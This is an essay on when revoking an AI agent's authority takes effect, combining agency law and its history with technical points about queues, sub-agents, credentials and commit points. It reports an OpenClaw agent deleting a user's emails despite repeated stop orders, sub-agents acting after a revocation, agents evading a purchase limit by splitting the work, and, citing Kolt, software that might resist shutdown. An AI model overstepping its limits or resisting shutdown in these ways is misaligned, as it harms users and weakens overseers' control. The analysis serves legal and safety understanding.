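# When revoking an AI agent's authority takes effect, and who bears the loss in the meantime

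## What is the gap between revoking an AI agent's authority and its last act?

An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that plans and takes actions for someone, such as answering a firm's customers, editing its files or buying its supplies. Lawyers call withdrawing the agent's permission to act revocation. The gap is the time between the revocation and the last act taken under the old authority. Revocation rarely stops everything at once, because the message has to reach the software and the model has to process it. Other programs working on the same task, and the businesses on the other side of the deal, may need separate messages. Acts in the gap can cost money, and somebody has to bear that cost.

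The problem is older than software. When a merchant dismissed a distant buying agent by letter, the agent might keep buying until the letter arrived. The rules courts developed for such cases are part of agency law, the law about people who act for others, and most of the terms for discussing the problem come from it.

### The parties and their authority

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American judge-made law, defines agency as a relationship in which two persons agree that one, the agent, will act on behalf of the other, the principal, and under the principal's control. A third party is anyone else the agent deals with, such as a supplier. Kleinberger's textbook (2011) describes the agent as the principal's "interface" with the rest of the world, and adds that a machine or computer program cannot be an agent. *Governing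 AI Agents* (2025) describes this as the apparent consensus among lawyers. The legal terms therefore fit software only by analogy, and "agent" on its own still means a human being or a company. Software also brings in another party, the provider, the company that builds or runs the AI agent for the principal.

An agent's power to bind the principal can come from actual or apparent authority. Actual authority rests on what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants, which can go beyond the literal instructions. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of someone told to send a document by overnight mail, who may choose the carrier because the task requires a choice and the principal did not make it. Apparent authority rests on what a third party reasonably believes, provided that the belief is based on something the principal said or did. A firm that introduces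 a woman to its suppliers as its buyer gives her apparent authority. If the firm later dismisses her in a private phone call, the suppliers still believe she is its buyer. Under the Restatement, the end of actual authority does not by itself end apparent authority, so a single revocation can end the two at different times.

Much depends on notice, which is broader than knowledge. Under the North Carolina General Assembly's *Notice; knowledge*, a section of that state's version of the Uniform Commercial Code (a model statute for business dealings), a person has notice of a fact if they know it, have received a notification of it, or have reason to know it from the circumstances. A sender can also "notify" someone who never learns the fact, as long as the sender took reasonable steps to inform them. This works tolerably well for people who receive mail, but it is less clear how it applies to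 a program that receives messages through a queue.

Before accepting an action, computer systems mostly check a credential, which is a digital proof of permission such as an access token. Credentials usually have an expiry time, and a service that has not been notified of a revocation may keep accepting the credential until then.

### Permission, binding and loss

People who ask whether a revocation "worked" may be asking whether the agent still had permission to act, whether its act binds the principal to the outsider, or who bears the loss.

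The answers can differ for the same act. Suppose a firm tells a human buyer at noon to stop buying, and at one o'clock the buyer places an order with a supplier that has heard nothing. The buyer had no permission, but the order may still bind the firm because the supplier had good reason to think the buyer spoke for it. After paying the supplier, the firm may be able to recover the money from the buyer, who disobeyed an instruction. Riedl and Desai give an example of such recovery, in which an agent with a $100 limit who spends $150 without authority would have to pay the $50 difference.

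Whether the agent had permission is a question between the principal and the agent, so the natural evidence is what the agent had been told. Whether the principal is bound is a question between the principal and the outsider, so the outsider's information is relevant. The question of who bears the loss can involve everyone, including people who had no part in the order, and the answer often depends on contracts and on who was careless. Software changes this last question most. Riedl and Desai point out that the law disciplines human agents with financial and even criminal penalties, which it cannot impose on a program. An AI agent has no money to repay the $50, so the firm, the provider or the supplier must bear the loss.

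### A purchasing example

A firm uses an AI agent to buy parts from a supplier, and has told the supplier so. The agent has passed some of the work to a sub-agent, a second piece of software with its own credential. The manager then decides to stop all purchases.

| Time | Event | Value of orders placed later |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | The manager sends a revocation | $20,000 |
| 10:00:02 | The revocation enters the AI agent's message queue | $20,000 |
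| 10:00:40 | The AI agent orders parts for $12,000 | $8,000 |
| 10:01:10 | The model reads the message and stops | $8,000 |
| 10:20:00 | The sub-agent, which nobody told, orders parts for $8,000 | none |
| 10:30:00 | The credentials expire | none |
| 10:45:00 | The firm tells the supplier | none |

The gap here lasts twenty minutes, from the manager's message to the sub-agent's order. It could have lasted longer, because the sub-agent's credential was valid for another ten minutes. The length of the gap doesn't settle when the authority ended, and the table lists several possible answers.

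The manager would probably say the revocation took effect at 10:00:00, because from that second the firm no longer wanted the parts. On this view both orders, $20,000 in all, came too late. But nothing had reached the AI agent by then. The message reached it at 10:00:02, in the sense that a letter in an office mailbox has reached the office. Choosing 10:00:02 makes no difference to the money in this case, though it would if an order had gone out at 10:00:01.

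At 10:01:10 the message entered the model's context, the text the model works from when it decides what to do next. If authority lasts until then, the AI agent still had it when it placed the $12,000 order. The sub-agent's case is harder because it never received a message. If its authority depends on the AI agent's, it also ended at 10:01:10, before the $8,000 order. If each piece of software needs its own message, the sub-agent still had authority when it placed that order.

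It would be odd to call 10:30 the moment of revocation, because the credentials would have expired then even if the manager had done nothing. An engineer might still prefer that time, since a service that checks credentials would refuse any later order. But a credential determines only what a service will accept, not what its holder is allowed to do. A dismissed employee's key, for example, may still open the door. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) similarly distinguishes the tools an AI agent can invoke from the actions it is allowed to take.

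The supplier can argue most strongly for 10:45, because it had no reason before then to doubt either order. The software's permission to buy and its power to bind the firm need not end at the same time. Its permission might end earlier, while the firm still owes the supplier the price of orders placed up to a later time. Which time the law chooses for each, and who pays for the parts, depends on rules about notice, reliance and fault that need separate treatment.

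The delay between 10:00:02 and 10:01:10 is realistic. OpenClaw's *Steering queue*, part of the documentation for a widely used AI agent, warns that a message can be visible or acknowledged as sent before the running system has taken it in. An ordinary message does not interrupt a tool call (an action, such as a search or an order, that the model asks other software to carry out) that is already under way. Nor does an ordinary message asking the agent to stop confirm that work has stopped; OpenClaw has a separate stop command for that. According to GitHub's *steering and queueing*, which documents a kit for building on the company's Copilot assistant, a new message by default waits until the current round of work is over. A developer can mark it as immediate, but it still takes effect only after any tool call the model has already committed to.

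Larger systems have more steps, and so more points at which a revocation could be said to take effect. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, count six stages, from the issuer's record of the revocation to the point at which no further effects occur, and observe that a system may report success at several of the earlier ones. They tested this with two receivers, each serving four gateways, the checkpoints through which an AI agent's tool calls pass. Both receivers acknowledged and stored the revocation, but the researchers had cut the link between one receiver and its gateways. Of the 225 calls made afterwards, 112 took effect, and these were exactly the calls handled by the four isolated gateways. The proportion therefore reflects the experiment's design and doesn't indicate how often such links fail in ordinary use. The experiment does show that a system can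 have a revocation stored on disk while half of its gateways still accept the old permission.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent to look through an email inbox and suggest deletions, but to do nothing until told. According to Yue's account and screenshot, as reported by Willison (2026), the agent issued commands to clear out old mail anyway. Yue told it not to do that at 6:01 PM, to stop at 6:02, and again, in capitals, at 6:03, but it kept issuing them. Yue finally ran to the computer to halt it. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in its register of AI incidents, puts the loss at hundreds of emails.

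According to Yue, the inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software condenses earlier text to make room in the context, and the instruction to wait was lost. Strictly speaking, this was not a revocation, because Yue had never given permission to delete anything, but the timing problem is the same. The screenshot shows only when Yue sent each message. The model may have had those messages in its context and carried on regardless, or it may not have received them yet, which would be a quite different failure.

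### Why software makes the gap matter more

A gap of twenty minutes is short by the standards of a merchant waiting on the post. What has changed is how much can happen inside it. *VERA* (2026), a paper on withdrawing one link in a chain of delegated permissions, suggests a budget for the number of acts that may still go through on stale authority:

acts = v × (TTL + δ)

Here v is the rate of action, TTL ("time to live") is the lifetime of the credential, and δ is the time news of the revocation takes to spread. An AI agent that places two orders a minute on a thirty-minute credential, with a one-minute delay, could place 62 orders. A human buyer who places two a day would most likely place none in the same half hour. The formula gives an allowance for planning and assumes a steady rate of action. The paper leaves measurements from large working systems to others.

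The gap grows when a firm must also notify outsiders that it has revoked the agent's authority. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue that conventional notice cannot keep pace with an AI agent that deals with many counterparties at machine speed, and that the principal stays exposed until notice arrives. They propose their own registration system as the remedy, so they have some interest in making the exposure look large. But the delay is real whether or not their remedy would work, because a firm that has to warn two hundred suppliers one by one will reach the last well after the first.

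Software also divides its work more readily than people do. A command in Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for programming, splits one large change among 5 to 30 sub-agents. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes an experimental mode in which one copy leads a team of others. Each has its own context, and the others start without the lead's conversation history. A sender must write to each recipient separately, and a copy asked to shut down first finishes its current call. So the lead may have read an instruction that is missing from the text the others act on. Limits can fail in the same way as stop messages. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who authorises the purchase of one item, and an AI agent that hands the job to two purchasing agents with a limit of one item each. Both obey their limits, and the user gets two items.

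Finally, an action can complete after the program that started it has stopped. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) defines an action's commit point as the point past which the tool can no longer revoke the action by itself, as when it has handed an email over for delivery. The AI agent's order at 10:00:40 had passed its commit point, so the message that the model read thirty seconds later could prevent only further orders. Other actions may be waiting elsewhere, still short of their commit points. Khan found that actions could complete even after a user had cancelled the run or it had hit a time limit. Withdrawing the agent's credential may not stop them either, because a service that has already accepted a request may carry it out without checking the credential again.

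Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, construct a case in which every ordinary sign of a successful stop is present, but a transaction can still go through. Before the shutdown, an AI agent has placed a message in a queue and made a reservation with an outside service. The controller then receives confirmation of the cancellation, revokes the original access token and sees the local program exit. A remote worker can still pick up the queued message and complete the reserved transaction. The three signs were accurate about their own parts of the system, but none covered the queue. The purchasing firm faces a simpler version of this problem. If the manager had shut the AI agent down at 10:00:01, the $12,000 order would not have gone out, but the sub-agent, running separately on its own credential, could still have placed its order at 10:20.

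## When does revocation end a human agent's authority?

Under fairly settled American law, a human buyer's authority to purchase for the firm would end when the buyer had notice of the revocation. It would not end when the manager decided to stop buying or sent the message. An order placed while the message is still on its way is normally authorised, so the firm has to pay for it and has no claim against the buyer for disobedience.

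### The events that end authority

Section 3.06 of the American Law Institute's Restatement lists the events that can end actual authority, and the sections after it specify when most of them take effect.

| Event | When actual authority ends |
|---|---|
| The principal revokes it (§ 3.10) | When the agent has notice |
| The agent renounces it (§ 3.10) | When the principal has notice |
| The two have agreed on an end (§ 3.09) | As agreed |
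| Circumstances change (§ 3.09) | When the agent should reasonably conclude that the principal would no longer assent |
| A human principal dies (§ 3.07) | When the agent has notice of the death |
| A human principal loses mental capacity (§ 3.08) | When the agent has notice that the loss is permanent, or that a court has found incapacity |
| A company that is the principal ceases to exist (§ 3.07) | At once, except as other law provides |
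| A human agent dies (§ 3.07) | At once |

Section 3.10 applies regardless of what the parties have agreed. A firm that has promised a purchasing agent full discretion for a year can withdraw it after a week, though it may have to pay damages for breaking the promise. *By Terms Of Original Agreement*, part of an older American textbook, treats this as the difference between the power to end an agency and the right to end it.

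Under § 3.10, the principal has to express the revocation to the agent. If a board resolves to dismiss its buyer but leaves the resolution in the minute book, it has not revoked the buyer's authority under that section. But if the buyer hears of the resolution from a colleague, the authority can still end under § 3.09, which covers any circumstances from which the agent should infer that the principal no longer wants the act. For example, a buyer who is looking for parts for a machine and learns that the machine has burned should infer, without being told, that the firm no longer needs the parts.

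Under § 5.01(3), a person has notice of a fact if they know it, have reason to know it, have received an effective notification of it, or should know it to fulfil a duty they owe to someone else. A buyer who reads the dismissal letter knows of the dismissal, and one who comes to work and finds a successor at the desk has reason to know of it. If the letter lies unopened in the tray where the buyer gets business mail, the buyer has probably received a notification. A buyer whose job includes checking a list of cancelled orders every morning should know what is on the list, even on a morning when they skip the check.

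To be effective, a notification must take the form that the parties' agreement or the law requires. If neither requires a particular form, it must be sent in a reasonable manner. A letter to an address that the firm knows is out of date would probably not be effective.

Notice also determines when the firm can blame the buyer for an order. Under § 8.09 of the American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Agency, an agent has a duty to act only within the scope of actual authority. Revocation puts the buyer in breach of that duty only for orders placed after notice.

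### How far the rule follows from the agent's belief

Much of the notice rule follows from § 2.01, which ties actual authority to the agent's reasonable belief, at the time of acting, about what the principal wants. Suppose a firm tells its buyer on Monday to buy copper, and on Tuesday the manager decides against it but tells nobody. The buyer still has authority on Tuesday, because it is reasonable to believe, from everything the firm has said, that it still wants copper. That authority ends on Wednesday, when the manager telephones the buyer to say that the firm no longer wants copper. Authority would also end without a call if the buyer ignored obvious signs that the firm had changed its mind, because any belief that it still wanted copper would then be unreasonable.

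The definition alone thus accounts for knowledge and for reason to know. Arguably it also accounts for neglected duties, since a belief that an agent holds only because they skipped a check is hardly reasonable.

Notification is harder to derive. Suppose the dismissal letter reaches the buyer's office at nine, while the buyer is away at a trade fair, and at ten the buyer orders copper there. The buyer believes the firm still wants the copper and has no reason to think otherwise. Under § 2.01 alone, the buyer still has authority. Under § 3.10, the authority may have ended at nine, because a person can have notice of a letter without having read it. Under *Knowledge and Notice*, a section of the partnership law in the Minnesota Statutes, for example, a person receives a notification when it comes to their attention or when someone duly delivers it to their place of business.

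Section 2.02, which the casebook chapter *Agency Law* reprints, offers one way to reconcile the two sections. An agent's reading of the principal's wishes is reasonable if a reasonable person in the agent's position would share it in light of the context, including circumstances "of which the agent has notice". If the unopened letter is one of those circumstances, the law judges the buyer at the fair as though the buyer had read it. The sections are then consistent, but only because the definition of a reasonable belief already includes notice, so the agent's belief can no longer explain why delivery of the letter should count.

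A better explanation for the delivery rule is that the agent should bear the risk of leaving a delivered message unread. The principal can get a letter to the agent's office but cannot make the agent open it. If only reading counted, an agent who expected to be dismissed could prolong the authority by leaving the mail unopened, and the principal would struggle to prove when the agent read it. Under the delivery rule, the sender bears the risk until the message arrives, when it passes to the recipient. The drawback is that an agent with a good excuse for not reading the letter can lose authority without knowing it.

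### From Roman land to railroad bonds

The concern for an agent who has not yet heard of the revocation goes back to Roman law. In the Digest, the collection of legal writings that the emperor Justinian issued in 533, the jurist Paulus discusses a man who asks an agent to buy land and later writes to forbid it (Digest 17.1.15). The agent buys the land before he learns of the change. Paulus holds the man liable to the agent, so that the agent does not suffer a loss.

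The relationship was mandate, a contract to carry out a task for someone without pay. Such a buyer ordinarily bought in his own name, so Paulus was deciding who ultimately had to bear the price, not whether the seller could sue the man who gave the instruction. His test was also narrower than modern notice, because it protected the buyer until he actually knew of the revocation. On that wording, an unopened letter would not have ended his protection.

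An American judge applied the Roman idea in 1846. In *United States v. Jarvis*, in the federal district court in Maine, the government sued Leonard Jarvis, its former navy agent for Boston and Charlestown, for a balance on his accounts. His term could last up to four years, but the president could remove him at any time. The government removed him six months early, and he first heard of it when his successor was appointed. That was three days before the quarter ended, too late to give notice on his rented office, so he owed another quarter's rent. He also paid $200 to settle the claim of a clerk he had hired for the full year.

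Judge Ware told the jury that a principal may revoke at any time but must answer to the agent for engagements that the agent made in good faith, in the proper business of the agency, before notice of the revocation. Likewise, he said, an agent who quit without reasonable notice or good cause would owe the principal for the resulting loss. Ware took much of this from Roman law and from the French jurists Domat and Pothier, and admitted that the decided cases might offer no precise authority for all of it. In Pothier's example, a customer who orders a house may cancel after the builder has bought materials and hired workmen, but must make good the builder's loss.

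*Jarvis* is a useful but indirect precedent for the gap. Jarvis had rented the office and hired the clerk before he was removed, so the dispute concerned continuing obligations from earlier commitments, not a new purchase after the revocation. As worded, Ware's rule covers both kinds of case.

Thirty-one years later, in *Hatch v. Coddington* (1877), the US Supreme Court stated broadly that recalling an agent's authority does not affect people who deal with the agent before they have notice of the recall. A railroad's board had given its president, Rice, wide powers to borrow money, buy iron and pledge the company's bonds. Early in 1859 the board passed two more resolutions, which let the acting president dispose of the bonds. Rice signed a contract with Coddington that April, and the other side later argued that the new resolutions had already withdrawn Rice's power.

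The court disagreed, mainly because two people can hold the same power at once and the later resolutions did not mention Rice's. It added that nobody had told Coddington of those resolutions, and that Coddington, who had seen the original resolution, could rely on it until notified. The remark about notice supported a result the court had already reached. It protects Coddington, the outsider, and leaves open what Rice himself had to know.

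Later writers drew this distinction more clearly. Williston, in *The Law Of Contracts*, explained that receipt of a notice ends the agency between principal and agent, but that the principal must also notify outsiders to be free of liability to them. The Montana Code Annotated's *Circumstances That Terminate Agency Not Coupled With Interest* (2023), which descends from a nineteenth-century model code, similarly provides that the agency ends "as to every person having notice". The agency can therefore end for the buyer on Monday and for a supplier on Friday, if those are the days they receive notice. The Restatement covers the supplier's side in a separate section, § 3.11.

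### Death and incapacity without notice

For a long time the common law protected agents when a letter revoking their authority was slow to arrive, but not when news of the principal's death was slow. In *Blades v Free* (1829), a man went abroad and died there, leaving at his English home a woman who had lived with him as his wife. A tradesman supplied her with goods before the news arrived, and the court held that the dead man's executor did not have to pay. In *Smout v Ilbery* (1842), a husband sailed for China and died, and the news took months to arrive. His wife, who had run the household on his credit, went on buying meat. The supplier sued her and lost, because she had concealed nothing and had no better means than the supplier of knowing that her husband was dead. Under the two cases, a supplier in this position could recover from neither the dead man's estate nor his agent.

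Williston cites both for the rule that a principal's death revokes the agent's power even if neither the agent nor the outsider knows of it.

Under the milder Roman rule, the principal's death ended a mandate that was still unperformed, but an agent who carried it out without knowing of the death could still recover from the estate. The jurists justified this exception on grounds of convenience. *La exclusión del principio mandatum morte dissolvitur en el derecho romano*, a study of the rule's limits, lists the unaware agent among the exceptions, along with cases where performance had already begun.

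The strict common-law rule has some logic. An agent acts on someone's behalf and under that person's control, and a dead person can't control anyone. The principal's property has passed to heirs and creditors who never chose the agent. The parties can also usually prove the date of death, whereas the only evidence of when a distant agent heard about it may be the agent's own word.

The argument from control, however, would also end authority in two cases where the agent keeps it. A principal who has posted a revocation no longer wants the act, and a principal at sea may be unable to control anyone. As for the heirs, they take the estate with its debts. The dead person chose to do business through somebody far away and benefited from it, so it seems fair that the estate should bear the risk of slow news. A provable date of death helps a court afterwards, but it doesn't help an agent who must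 decide today whether to place an order.

American judges began to narrow the rule in the nineteenth century. In *Ish v. Crane* (1858), an Ohio court read the older authorities as voiding an agent's acts after the principal's death only if the agent had to perform them in the principal's own name, as with a deed. When the case came back in 1862, the court restated the result, saying that the principal's heirs could not deny a contract the agent had made in good faith, within the apparent authority and without knowing of the death. The court softened the rule without giving a very satisfying reason for its limit. Whether the estate had to honour a bargain now depended on the form of the transaction, even though the agent was equally unaware of the death in either case.

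The rules for other events followed no single principle either. By Williston's account, the principal's bankruptcy ended an agency, apparently even without notice, but appointing a receiver to manage the principal's property ended it only on notice. At common law, a woman's marriage revoked a power of attorney she had given, and someone who kept dealing with her agent without knowing she had married could not enforce the bargain against her.

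Courts also divided over mental incapacity. In *Drew v Nunn* (1879), a husband let a tradesman understand that his wife could buy on his credit, then became insane, and she kept ordering. The English Court of Appeal treated the insanity as ending her authority, but made the husband pay after he recovered, because the tradesman had relied on his earlier conduct and did not know of the illness. In *Yonge v Toynbee* (1910), Toynbee hired the solicitors Wontner & Sons in August 1908 to act in a defamation case, and doctors certified him as of unsound mind soon afterwards. The firm did not learn of this until 1909 and carried on with the case in the meantime. The court held that the firm's authority had ended when Toynbee became insane, and ordered it to pay the other side's costs even though it had not known of his illness.

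Among the American sources, Williston wrote that a principal's insanity revoked an agent's powers only on notice, while the official commentary to the older Restatement took notice to be unnecessary. *Does the Agency Die When the Principal Becomes Mentally Incapacitated?*, an article on that commentary, criticizes it for leaving unclear how long the incapacity had to last. The commentary implied that eight hours of insanity would leave the agency intact, and the article suggests that the drafters may have picked that figure to allow for a principal's sleep. The commentary gave no answer for a day, a week or a month. The argument from certainty has some force for death, but it works badly for incapacity, which often has no clear starting date.

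These cases all reflect a disagreement about where authority comes from. If it comes from the principal's continuing will, death and insanity should end it at once, but so should a change of mind that the principal has told nobody about. If it comes from the agent's reasonable belief, it survives a death or change of mind that the agent doesn't know about. The common law had used the first theory for death and the second for revocation. The third Restatement adopts the second theory in § 2.01 and mostly keeps to it, so under §§ 3.07 and 3.08 death and incapacity end authority only when the agent has notice.

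Legislatures have moved in the same direction. Under the California Civil Code's *Termination Of Agency* (2010), a good-faith transaction binds the principal and their heirs if the person dealing with the agent had no actual knowledge of the principal's revocation, death or incapacity.

Under the modern rule in § 3.08, a principal's incapacity ends the agent's authority only once the agent has notice that the incapacity is permanent or that a court has found it. An agent who knows only that the principal has been confused for a week may therefore keep the authority, unless the circumstances are enough to end it under § 3.09. A principal can also provide in writing that the authority will survive incapacity, as people commonly do when they choose someone to manage their affairs in old age. The modern rule covers only principals who are human beings. When a company ceases to exist, or another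 body suspends its powers, § 3.07 ends the agent's authority "except as provided by law", and does not mention notice. For a buyer whose employer is a company, this provision may matter more than the rules on death.

English law is less settled. *Contracts Made by Agents on Behalf of Principals with Latent Mental Incapacity* (2015) describes the common law on these contracts as undeveloped. It argues that a principal with a hidden incapacity can generally give an agent actual authority for as long as the agent is reasonably unaware of the incapacity. This view is close to the American rule but hard to reconcile with *Yonge v Toynbee*.

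### Germany, France and Switzerland

The main codes of continental Europe also protect an agent who has not heard of the revocation, but they use different tests. Suppose again that a letter of revocation reaches a buyer's office at nine, and the buyer places an order elsewhere at ten and reads the letter at eleven. The seller does not know about the revocation.

| Law | Position of the ten o'clock order | Test |
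|---|---|---|
| Restatement | Probably outside the buyer's actual authority | Notice, which delivery can give |
| Germany | Outside it, if the office would normally have dealt with the post by then | Arrival of the revocation |
| France | Valid | The agent's ignorance |
| Switzerland | Binds the principal | The agent's awareness |

German law separates the agent's power to bind the principal from the underlying contract, such as a mandate or employment contract. Under § 168 of the Civil Code (the BGB), the power normally ends with that contract, but the principal can also revoke it while the contract continues. Revocation is a declaration, and under the general rule in § 130, a declaration to someone who is absent takes effect when it reaches them. German courts treat a declaration as having reached the recipient once the recipient could ordinarily be expected to learn of it.

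Under Section 168, the principal may address the revocation to either the agent or the outsider with whom the agent is to deal. A German firm can therefore end its buyer's power to deal with one supplier by telling that supplier, even if the buyer has heard nothing. Under the American rule in § 3.10 of the Restatement, the revocation has to go to the agent.

Under § 674 of the BGB, a mandate that ends other than by revocation is treated as continuing, for the agent's benefit, until the agent learns or ought to have learned that it has ended. The section excludes revocation because a revocation of the mandate has to reach the agent in any case. The section is seldom needed when the principal dies, because under § 672 a mandate is presumed to continue after the principal's death. German law therefore starts from roughly the opposite position to *Blades v Free* on the principal's death.

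The French Civil Code has a simpler rule. Under article 2008, what an agent does is valid if the agent did not know that the principal had died or that the mandate had ended for any other reason. As worded, the article treats revocation and death alike and has no separate rule for letters that have arrived but not been read. Article 2005 applies when the principal has told the agent of the revocation but not the outsider. The principal cannot rely on the revocation against an outsider who did not know of it, but can recover from the agent.

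Article 37 of the Swiss Code of Obligations comes closest to Paulus's rule. Until the agent becomes aware that the power has ended, the agent's acts bind the principal, or the principal's successors, as if the power still existed, unless the outsider knew that it had ended. Paulus gave the agent only a claim for reimbursement, whereas Article 37 upholds the transaction itself.

So under all three codes and the Restatement, a principal's unexpressed change of mind does not end the agent's authority. The texts differ on the period after a revocation is delivered but before the agent reads it, when the French and Swiss texts favour the agent and the German and American ones favour the principal.

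### Powers the principal cannot take back

A few powers survive even a revocation that the holder has read and understood. The main kind is what the American Law Institute's text calls a power given as security. Suppose a borrower pledges shares to a lender and gives the lender power to sell them if the borrower defaults. The power looks like an agent's authority, but the lender holds it for the lender's own protection, and it would not protect the lender if the borrower could cancel it on the day of the default. Under §§ 3.12 and 3.13, therefore, neither the borrower's revocation nor the borrower's loss of capacity ends the power unless the parties have agreed otherwise. The borrower's death does not end it either, if the debt survives. The power ends when the borrower pays the debt, when using the power becomes illegal or impossible, or when the lender gives it up.

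The other kind is a share-voting proxy that the parties have made irrevocable in the way a statute allows. Calling any other power "irrevocable" does not make it so. A buyer whose contract calls the appointment irrevocable for five years still loses actual authority when notified of dismissal, and can at most sue the firm for breach of contract.

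## Does the law of agency apply when the agent is software?

The rule that authority ends when the agent has notice applies to an agent in the legal sense, which software is not. Agency is a relationship that two persons agree to, and § 1.04 of the Restatement defines a person as a human being, an organisation, a government or some other entity that can hold rights and owe obligations. An AI agent is none of these, and it cannot agree to take on a purchasing job.

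Under the official commentary on § 1.04, programs are "at present" instrumentalities of the people who use them. Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* notes that "at present" leaves room for a different rule later. Kolt adds that the commentary cites only one article in support and ignores earlier scholars who disagreed. One of them, Fischer, argued in 1997 that the law should treat a computer like a human agent whenever a principal uses it like one.

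If the AI agent in the purchasing example is not a legal agent, the manager's message at 10:00:00 needs some other legal description. Lawyers have proposed treating the software as the firm's tool, applying agency rules to it by analogy, or focusing on its provider instead. The message has a different legal effect under each approach.

### Software as the firm's own instrument

If the AI agent is a tool, an order it sends is the firm's own order, as though the manager had typed it. The firm has delegated no authority, so there is none to revoke. The manager's message matters only if it keeps the order from going out or if the supplier learns of it in time. Otherwise a court would look at what the firm's conduct led the supplier to believe, because contract law generally goes by what people show each other rather than what they privately intend.

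*State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Company v. Alfred E. Bockhorst* (1972), an early Tenth Circuit case about a computer's mistake, is close to a case about a failed revocation. Bockhorst's car insurance had lapsed in August 1969 because he had not paid the premium. At about 12:45 a.m. on October 4, he had an accident that killed a pedestrian. Later that morning he mailed a check for the premium and told State Farm's local agent what had happened. The agent collected the check at about 1 p.m. and forwarded it to the regional office without mentioning the accident or the time of payment.

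By Monday, State Farm's claims staff knew about the accident and doubted that the policy covered it. Another department had meanwhile entered the payment into a computer and, according to trial testimony, learned of the accident too late to remove the entry. The computer issued a notice reinstating the policy from 12:01 a.m. on October 4, about 44 minutes before the accident. State Farm mailed the notice on October 10 and did not tell Bockhorst until November 18 that he had no coverage.

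State Farm argued that a computer had unavoidably produced the notice, and that the company had never deliberately given up its right to refuse. The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held the company to the reinstated policy. The judges reasoned that a computer follows the information and directions people give it, and that State Farm's staff had left out the critical facts. They also refused to separate what the claims staff knew from what the other department did. On the same reasoning, the purchasing firm would have to answer for both the manager's decision to stop and the order that went out forty seconds later, and could not defend itself by arguing that one part of its operation had not yet acted on the decision made in another.

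*Bockhorst* concerned an insurer's waiver of a right under Kansas law, and State Farm's weeks of silence after mailing the notice probably weakened its case. The judges were also thinking of a machine that did exactly what its inputs determined, whereas an AI model may take an action that nobody at the firm specified. A firm might therefore argue that an order nobody foresaw is not its act. The best reply is probably that the firm chose to let the software place orders and the supplier had no say in that choice.

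American legislation also treats software as a tool. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), a model statute that nearly every state has adopted, calls a program that acts without human review an "electronic agent", but the official commentary describes such a program as a tool of the person who uses it. Under § 9, an electronic record is attributable to a person if it was that person's act, and its legal effect depends on the context and any agreement between the parties. Under § 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no human was aware of what they did.

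Section 10 provides relief from some errors, but it mainly protects a human who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's program. It would do little for a firm whose own AI agent ordered parts too late. The firm would generally have to rely on its agreement with the supplier or on the ordinary law of mistake.

The Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024), which the UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) drafted for countries to adopt, has a similar rule. The parties to a contract can agree on a procedure for attributing an automated system's actions. If they have not, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system to perform it. However, the other party cannot rely on an action that the user could not reasonably have expected if that party knew or should have known that the user did not expect it. A supplier would have little reason to think that an order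 for the kind of parts the firm usually buys was unexpected. Neither attribution rule depends on when the AI agent read the manager's message, although § 15 of the American act has its own test for when an electronic message counts as received.

Some contract scholars doubt this approach can cover every case. Toomey argues that when two people agree to be bound by an AI model's output, contract law enforces the agreement between them. The contracts scholar Hoffman accepts this for easy cases but objects that Toomey merely assumes all cases have the same form. One of Hoffman's examples is a purchasing agent that completes 12,000 transactions with hundreds of suppliers over a weekend.

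In agency law, a principal can ratify an unauthorised act by approving it afterwards, so a court could ask which of the 12,000 purchases the firm had ratified. If the law instead treats every purchase as the firm's own act from the start, there is nothing to ratify. This approach is simpler and protects the suppliers, but it gives a court no way to say that the software exceeded its permission.

### Agency rules by analogy

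Kolt uses agency law to study AI agents but does not directly examine how courts should apply it to them. The comparison is attractive because AI agents, like employees, work from incomplete instructions. A user who asks an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform has not said which platform to use, what to sell or how to market it. The software has to interpret the request, much as § 2.02 of the Restatement requires a human agent to interpret a principal's wishes.

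The rules on delegation are useful in the same way. A human agent can normally appoint a subagent only in an emergency or if the agent reasonably believes that the principal consents. Under this rule, we would ask whether the AI agent in the purchasing example was entitled to pass work to the sub-agent at all, a question that doesn't arise if both programs are simply the firm's tools.

The analogy also allows for revocation, so the firm could say that the AI agent's permission to buy ended at a particular moment, even if the supplier could still hold the firm to an order. Determining that moment requires adapting the notice rule to software, which is difficult because, according to Kolt, it is unclear how anyone would establish what an AI agent knows or should know. Ayres and Balkin, whose article Kolt cites on this point, would ascribe intentions to the software and judge it by objective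 standards. That approach would work better for a rule based on delivery of the notice than for one based on actual knowledge.

The main objection is that it is unclear how the penalties that restrain human agents would restrain software. Developers could perhaps build software that cared about its own money, but the philosopher Matthew Oliver, whom Kolt quotes, points out that this would create the conflicts of interest that agency law exists to control. Kolt adds that software that valued its own freedom might resist being shut down, which would be especially bad because a firm may need to revoke its authority. AI agents also often fail through incompetence, which penalties do not fix.

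Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, reply that nobody needs to discipline software the way the law disciplines people. They use agency law to specify which harms to avoid and which goals to meet, then look for engineering that does both. Much of their answer relies on APIs (application programming interfaces), through which programs make requests of one another. An AI agent cannot buy blueberries from a shop unless the shop's system accepts the order. The shop's server can therefore prevent a dismissed buyer from ordering again, which a lawsuit can only discourage. Developers can also leave software very little room to disobey a duty to report to the principal, whereas a human agent has plenty.

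This is a good answer to the worry about penalties, but it doesn't settle who is bound when the technical control fails. In the purchasing example, nobody had set the supplier's system to refuse orders, so it would have accepted the $12,000 order. Desai and Riedl take the supplier's position seriously and criticize Kolt for concentrating on harm to principals. They argue that if principals could keep the good bargains and disown the bad ones, outsiders could never rely on agents. This is a strong reason to hold the firm to the order, though it applies equally if the software is only a tool.

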